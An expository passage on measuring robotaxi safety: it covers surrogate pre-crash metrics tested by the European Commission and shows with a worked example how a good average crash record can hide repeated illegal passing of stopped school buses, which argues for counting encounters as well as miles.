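Regulators can also look for signs of danger that appear before a crash. The European Commission tested two measures on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it could tell which was the crash about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time from the time to collision. Regulators can use these measures to detect tailgating long before it causes a death. But a car that passes a stopped school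 bus would score well on both if the road in front of the car was clear.

A fleet can therefore have a good average safety record while repeatedly breaking a rule. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over a given distance and a robotaxi fleet has 4, a reduction of 80%. The fleet also passes 500 school buses illegally, and each pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring a child. That adds an expected 0.05 crashes, which lowers the reduction from 80% to 79.75%, a difference too small to detect in any crash statistic.

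The quarter of a percentage point matters, though someone who cares only about the total might dismiss it. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess until a child is hurt, and it could be much higher at a stop where children usually cross in front of the bus. The fleet shares its software, so every car may repeat the mistake in the same situation. The risk also falls on children who get nothing from the fleet's good record on freeways.

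Regulators can measure both, but they need different data for each. Consumer Reports asks for the miles each system has driven, because crash counts mean little without them. For the school bus rule, regulators need the number of stopped buses the cars encountered rather than the miles they drove. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a small share of 10,000 encounters but a very large share of 40.
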